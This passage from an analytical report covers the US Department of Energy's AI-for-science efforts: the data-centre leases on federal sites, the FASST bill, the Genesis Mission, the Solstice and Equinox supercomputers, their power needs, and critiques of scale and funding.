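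According to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026), DOE then chose four of the 16 sites: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River. It did not choose Argonne or Portsmouth, a former uranium enrichment plant in Ohio, but Portsmouth has since become the largest project. The table shows the status of the four sites where DOE has announced a partner or rejected proposals.

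| Site | Planned data centre (megawatts) | Planned power supply | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio | 10,000 | New power plant, within a $33 billion energy investment | OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would lease most of the campus |
| Paducah, Kentucky | 1,800 | 2,000 megawatts of gas, plus batteries | DOE chose developers in July 2026; completion due in 2031 |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | 1,000 | 2,000 megawatts, from gas at first and nuclear later | DOE chose a company in July 2026 to negotiate a lease |
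| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | None at present | None at present | DOE turned down the proposals in 2026, but may return to the idea |

SB Energy, owned by the Japanese company SoftBank, is the developer at Portsmouth. Shillcock (2026), in *OpenAI joins data center venture at former nuclear enrichment site*, described a six-year construction project that also involves Nvidia and DOE. Forster (2026), in *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus*, reported that OpenAI plans to lease most of the site. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, gave its size as 10 gigawatts, about 258 times Aurora's draw. The campus is still a plan. Steffen (2026), in *Federal officials tout $33B energy investment, massive data center in Southern Ohio*, reported that Tim Walsh, an assistant energy secretary, was in Cincinnati in October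 to promote it.

Paducah is another former enrichment plant. According to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026), the investment firm Brookfield will develop the data centre there and NextEra Energy will build the power plant. Private investors are to provide more than $100 billion, about three times the cost of the Manhattan Project in today's money. Energy Secretary Chris Wright presented the project as a way to use federal land to add power generation and win "the AI race".

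The department also says that the project will produce more electricity than it needs and so help to lower local bills. The margin is thin, since the gas plant would exceed the campus's needs by 200 megawatts, or 11%, and the loss of one large turbine could eliminate that surplus. The batteries could deliver up to 2,600 megawatts, but it is unclear for how long because the announcement does not give their capacity in megawatt-hours. In July, the power contract still needed approval from state regulators. DOE expects to finish cleaning up the site in 2065 at a cost of about $17 billion, according to ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026).

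DOE had offered companies two parcels of land at Oak Ridge (95 and 150 acres) and received proposals by December 2025. Pounds reported in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* in August 2026 that the department was declining the proposals for now to focus on completing the leases at Portsmouth and Paducah. A spokesman gave no other reason. The two surrounding counties were introducing two-year bans on data centres, though these do not apply within the city of Oak Ridge.

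This programme differs from Stevens's proposal, although the two are sometimes grouped together and DOE officials have called the programme part of a "Manhattan Project 2.0". Stevens wanted the government to build AI systems for its own scientists, while the programme lets private companies build data centres on government land. The Paducah announcement does not mention any share of the computing for the laboratories. DOE could complete all the leases without getting the models Stevens asked for.

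### The laboratories' research on data-centre power

The laboratories also study the power problem. In February 2026 Oak Ridge National Laboratory set up the Next Generation Data Centers Institute, where specialists in materials, computing and cybersecurity do work that includes improving efficiency and cooling. The laboratory's director, Stephen Streiffer, said he expected the electricity needed for AI data centres to double or triple in the coming decade. In its announcement, the laboratory also said that training one large language model takes "hundreds of megawatt-hours". That is far too low for a frontier model. Stevens's trillion-parameter example would take about 129,000 megawatt-hours at Aurora's power draw.

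Argonne researchers have also studied power supply with the Idaho and Oak Ridge laboratories, and found nuclear energy an attractive source of steady power for data centres, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Are nuclear power plants the key to powering our digital world?*. But companies want power within a few years, and licensing alone can take longer than that for a new reactor, which helps explain why Savannah River would start with gas. If AI shortened licensing as much as Stevens hopes, some of those reactors could come sooner. He does not seem to have publicly connected his energy argument to the supply problem in this way.

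## What did FASST and the Genesis Mission make of these arguments?

The FASST proposal adopted most of Stevens's plan, but Congress never funded it. The Genesis Mission has kept the aim of a national AI system for science and has begun to acquire large machines. It relies much more on companies, which supply computers, models and part of the money.

### From workshops to a DOE programme

The plan grew out of the laboratories' meetings. Stevens of Argonne, Nichols of Oak Ridge and Yelick of Berkeley chaired the first town halls in 2019 and published the results as *AI for Science*. A second round in 2022 identified six uses of AI. Those Hoisie lists include designing materials with chosen properties, running experiments with robots, replacing simulations with surrogates and controlling complex systems such as reactors and power grids. The laboratories published their conclusions in May 2023.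 *AI for Science, Energy and Security*, a set of slides by Stevens, Carter and colleagues (2023), cites DOE's computers, experimental facilities, data and workforce as the basis for its claim to lead. Stevens made much the same case to the Senate that September.

In October 2023 President Biden's executive order on AI told DOE to build foundation models with companies, universities and other agencies. DOE formally announced FASST in May 2024, and at the end of that month Stevens presented a "sketch of a plan" to the department's scientific computing advisers. The American Institute of Physics's *'AI for Science' Initiative at DOE Gains Traction* (2024) is the original source for his estimate that DOE would need "on the order of 2,000 more staff", with about 100 people to develop and evaluate each foundation model. His 11 examples of such models, in fields from particle physics to the electricity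 grid, would take up 1,100 of the new staff. The rest would presumably prepare data, run computers and adapt the models for particular uses. The total is only about 3% of the laboratories' workforce, but it is twice the number of researchers and developers he had told the Senate the leading AI groups employed.

Stevens also said that building the models could "completely consume" Frontier and Aurora, so DOE would need more supercomputers for other scientists to keep using those two. He expected about 200,000 researchers to use the finished models each day. He noted that Biden's order gave DOE a mandate for this work but no new money.

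### The $12 billion bill

The Department of Energy (DOE) published its FASST roadmap on 16 July 2024. *DOE Announces Roadmap for New Initiative for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gave the aim as building "the world's most powerful integrated scientific AI systems". The programme had four parts: data ready for training, computing, trustworthy models and applications. The computing part promised "highly energy efficient AI supercomputers", but the announcement gave no target for speed, power or performance per watt, and so did not adopt Stevens's numerical targets.

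The widely reported $12 billion comes from a Senate bill that Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski had introduced six days earlier. According to Utility Dive, the bill would have authorised $2.4 billion a year for five years. Hoisie's slides divide the same annual sum among the four parts of FASST, apparently with $1 billion for computing.

Stevens clearly influenced the U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024). As introduced, the bill required DOE's strategy to be consistent with the 2023 workshop report and with *AI for Energy*, both of which he had helped to write. It counted any model with more than a trillion parameters as frontier AI and called for at least eight research centres, each with $30 million or more a year. It also went further than Stevens had on electricity supply. Utility Dive reported that the bill would have required DOE to study data centres' growing demand, and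 federal regulators to consider using advanced computing to connect new power plants to the grid faster.

The House Science Committee approved its own version of Manchin's bill on 25 September 2024, according to Axios' *House Science advances two AI bills* (2024). The Senate energy committee advanced Manchin's bill on 19 November, the last action listed in AIP's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024). Manchin's bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

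On 23 January 2025, three days after Donald Trump returned to office, Hoisie presented the FASST budget at Brookhaven and then showed the same chart with question marks in place of the sums. He also outlined a "FASST 2.0", in which DOE scientists would get access to the best commercial models and test them on the department's hardest problems. DOE would use the results to help decide what to invest in. The laboratories planned a first trial for 28 February, with 1,000 scientists using a reasoning model from OpenAI. The change of order was sensible because DOE would learn where commercial models fell short before paying to build its own.

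### What the Genesis Mission requires

President Trump's order of 24 November 2025 told the energy secretary to create an American Science and Security Platform. The platform would combine the laboratories' supercomputers and secure cloud computing with scientific data, AI models and automated laboratories. The secretary had 90 days to identify the computing available for it, including what companies could offer, and to propose additions. He had 270 days to try to demonstrate a first version on at least one scientific problem. The order set no computing speed or power limit and provided no money of its own.

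Much of this resembles FASST. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) even describes the aim as "the world's most powerful scientific platform". But the new programme has the broader goal of doubling the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, counted 26 challenges, most of them based on research already under way at the laboratories. One is to deliver nuclear reactors twice as fast and cut their operating costs by more than half, which fits Stevens's hopes for AI in nuclear licensing. Others concern the grid and building better data centres faster. The FASST plans included models for renewable energy and carbon capture, whereas the Genesis challenges include finding underground oil and gas.

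Companies have a larger role too. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that companies had committed $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other support by November 2026. About 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion. DOE announced the first 278 projects in July, as Burt (2026) reported in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*.

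The White House asked Congress for $1.2 billion in fiscal year 2027 for a new DOE office of AI and quantum computing, but both chambers rejected the request. A Senate committee's draft allows about $467.8 million for Genesis work, roughly a fifth of what the FASST bill would have authorised each year. Darío Gil, the DOE under secretary who directs the mission, told Wilkinson that a shortage of money was keeping it from having the impact it should.

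### Stevens on Genesis in 2026

Stevens gave an online talk about the Genesis Mission on 3 February 2026. The announcement, *Decoding the Genesis Mission* (2026), called him "a key architect" of the programme. It said he would discuss Solstice and Equinox, two new machines for Argonne, and ModCon, a consortium that would train foundation models on scientific data. In a March interview, he compared the mission's urgency to that of the Manhattan Project, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Inside DOE's Genesis Mission to Power AI-Driven Science*. He cited global competition and rapid progress in AI, and described Argonne projects that analyse images and combine large physics datasets. Neither the announcement nor GovCIO's summary of the interview mentions electricity.

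### Solstice and Equinox

DOE announced both machines on 28 October 2025, four weeks before the Genesis order. Solstice is to have 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs and Equinox 10,000. Nvidia also supplies the network and the training software. Oracle is to build the machines. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025) said Oracle would give DOE researchers immediate access to other AI computers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and partners to build seven AI supercomputers for the U.S. gov't* noted that it was unclear whether Oracle would also manage Solstice and Equinox.

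Nvidia (2025) gave the combined speed of Solstice and Equinox as 2,200 exaflops for 4-bit numbers, nominally more than twice Stevens's 1,000-exaflop target. That is 20,000 trillion operations per second for each GPU, which matches Nvidia's peak rating for Blackwell when the chip can skip half the arithmetic because the numbers are zero. At 16 bits, without skipping, a Blackwell GPU performs about 2,500 trillion operations per second. At that rate, Solstice would reach about 250 exaflops, exceeding the 100 that Stevens wanted by 2027. Equinox would reach about 25, nearly matching Aurora with less than a sixth as many GPUs.

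Manufacturers rate a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs at about 120 kilowatts, including the central processors and network links inside it. For Solstice, this gives

100,000 × 120 kilowatts ÷ 72 ≈ 167 megawatts.

According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia's head of data centre product marketing said the Solstice phase would draw 200 megawatts, which is plausible if the total includes cooling, storage and the wider network. Solstice would then draw four to five times as much power as Aurora. Running at 200 megawatts all year, it would use about 1.75 million megawatt-hours, enough for about 167,000 American homes.

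| Machine | GPUs | Speed at 16 bits (exaflops) | Power (megawatts) | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 63,744 | 27 | 38.7 | Running |
| Equinox | 10,000 | 25 | 17–20 (estimate) | Due in the first half of 2026; no announced start |
| Solstice | 100,000 | 250 | 167–200 (estimate) | Expected in 2027 |

At 200 megawatts, Solstice would provide about 1.25 exaflops per megawatt, an eighth of Stevens's target and about the same as OpenAI's Abilene site. It would still be a large improvement for DOE. At 40% of its rated speed, it could train the trillion-parameter model from his 2024 talk in two weeks, using about 67,000 megawatt-hours. The 10-exaflop machine with Aurora's power draw would need almost a year and nearly five times as much electricity.

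It is less clear where Argonne would connect Solstice to power. Equinox is going into the same computing facility as Aurora, and the two machines together could use nearly all of the building's 60 megawatts. Solstice would need at least one new power supply several times as large. Lockwood, whose notes on Solstice list the few details the partners have disclosed, found it unclear where the machine would be located or who was paying for it. DOE described the arrangement as "shared investments and shared computing power", and Nvidia said that Solstice would include industry investments and uses. In their announcements, neither gave a price or said how much of the machine DOE's scientists would get.

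Equinox appears to be late. On 20 November, *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (Amir, 2026) described Lux, a machine at Oak Ridge, as the first Genesis supercomputer to go live. In early December there was still no public sign that Equinox was running.

### Why DOE changed how it buys computers

DOE has usually asked manufacturers to design supercomputers several years before delivery, often around chips that did not yet exist. Oak Ridge requested proposals for Frontier in 2018, and the machine entered the TOP500 in 2022. DOE announced Argonne's Aurora in 2015 for delivery in 2018, later turned it into an exascale project, and did not have all its processors in place until June 2023.

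In *To Meld A.I. With Supercomputers, National Labs Are Picking Up the Pace* (New York Times, 20 November 2025), Don Clark reported that Stevens had pushed for years to transform scientific computing with AI. Government laboratories often took five years or more to develop a powerful machine, while Stevens watched Amazon, Microsoft and xAI install large AI systems in months. DOE responded by working with Nvidia, AMD and Oracle, which would pay some of the costs. The department announced nine new supercomputers at three laboratories that October, according to Zhang (2025) in *DOE to Build Nine New Supercomputers at National Labs*.

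Lux suggests that the new approach can be faster. It took about 13 months from its announcement to its debut in 14th place on the TOP500, which Roach (2026) reported in *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*. Frontier took about four years, but it is much larger and was the world's fastest supercomputer when it appeared. Lux is the first of two systems in a $1 billion deal between AMD and DOE.

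DOE saves time mostly by accepting hardware that a company already makes. This suits AI and resembles Stevens's 2023 idea of replacing computing modules every two years. It suits simulation less well, because DOE gives up some influence over chip design just as manufacturers are concentrating on low-precision arithmetic. The partners also have a claim on the machines they help pay for, so scientists may get to use far fewer than all the GPUs in a 100,000-GPU computer at Argonne.

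### Was DOE rebuilding what industry already had?

Lockwood raised this concern in November 2024, when DOE asked for public comments on FASST. In *FASST will be DOE's opportunity to adapt, align, or...*, he argued that DOE had lost the buying power to shape the market. Four customers accounted for almost half of Nvidia's quarterly revenue, and each bought more than DOE's computing programmes could afford. He thought DOE should adopt industry's hardware, software and pace wherever it could. He estimated that at least 75% of the software needed for a national research computing network already existed commercially.

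He also found DOE's language about models confusing, because its experts talked about trillion-parameter foundation models and then cited successful scientific models with a few billion parameters, some of which took only a couple of hours to train. These examples seriously weaken the computing estimate, since models that small need very little computing and their success is not evidence for building a zettascale machine.

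Stevens had already given the advisory committee his answer, which was that companies were interested in science but "they can't afford to do it". By late 2026 the largest companies spend far more on computing than DOE does, so a lack of money is hard to accept as the reason. It is more likely that science is not a priority for them, since few customers would pay for a model of particle accelerator data. DOE has since followed much of Lockwood's advice by buying standard hardware and using commercial models, but it prepares scientific data itself.

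Lockwood thought DOE paid too much attention to energy efficiency and too little to where its electricity came from. Using 2022 emissions data, he estimated that a 20-megawatt supercomputer in California had about the same carbon footprint as a 16-megawatt one in Illinois or a 9-megawatt one in New Mexico. DOE could therefore cut emissions substantially just by choosing a different site. He also compared DOE with companies, which he praised for their climate goals. That comparison looks weaker now, because Google's and Microsoft's emissions rose as they built AI data centres, and the campus planned for DOE land at Paducah would run on gas.

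### Too many goals, and whose money?

IFP supported the Genesis Mission but thought it was trying to do too much. It pointed out that the Manhattan Project had one goal, not 26, and urged DOE to choose between solving particular problems and building a platform for all scientists. It doubted that the government could match industry's spending on computing and suggested that DOE might do better to coordinate projects and reduce their risk. It thought a new DOE model would be worthwhile if it was open, trained scientists in AI methods or used knowledge that only the laboratories had.

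DOE has mostly done the opposite, broadening the mission since the order by adding quantum computing and bringing in other agencies with their own problems to solve. Gil has responded to doubts about scale by asking for more money. He told Wilkinson that the mission was "a decade-long endeavor" that could not succeed at the intended scale without Congress. That may be true, but IFP argued that Congress would be more likely to pay for a few measurable results.

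Other scientists fear that Genesis will take money from their work. When DOE reorganised in late 2025, Cho reported concerns that new AI offices would be carved out of its Office of Science, which has a budget of $8.2 billion and funds everything from biofuels to particle physics. "We can't abandon the rest of science," one observer told him. In July 2026 the White House's science adviser acknowledged that total federal research funding was set to fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). By November there were reports that Gil's office was diverting research funds to Genesis, but Gil pushed back on them (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

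The published figures explain the suspicion that funds were diverted. According to IFP, DOE had awarded $320 million for the platform and offered another $294 million for work on the challenges, $614 million in all. A 2025 budget law had provided $265 million specifically for AI, including $115 million for the nuclear weapons side of the department. Even if all of that went to these awards, at least $349 million had to come from elsewhere, and IFP traced most of the funding to DOE's regular budget. Some of it pays for projects that the Office of Science already supported and that now carry the Genesis name, which would not be a diversion. Whether the rest was diverted depends on what DOE would otherwise have funded, which can't be determined from the totals.
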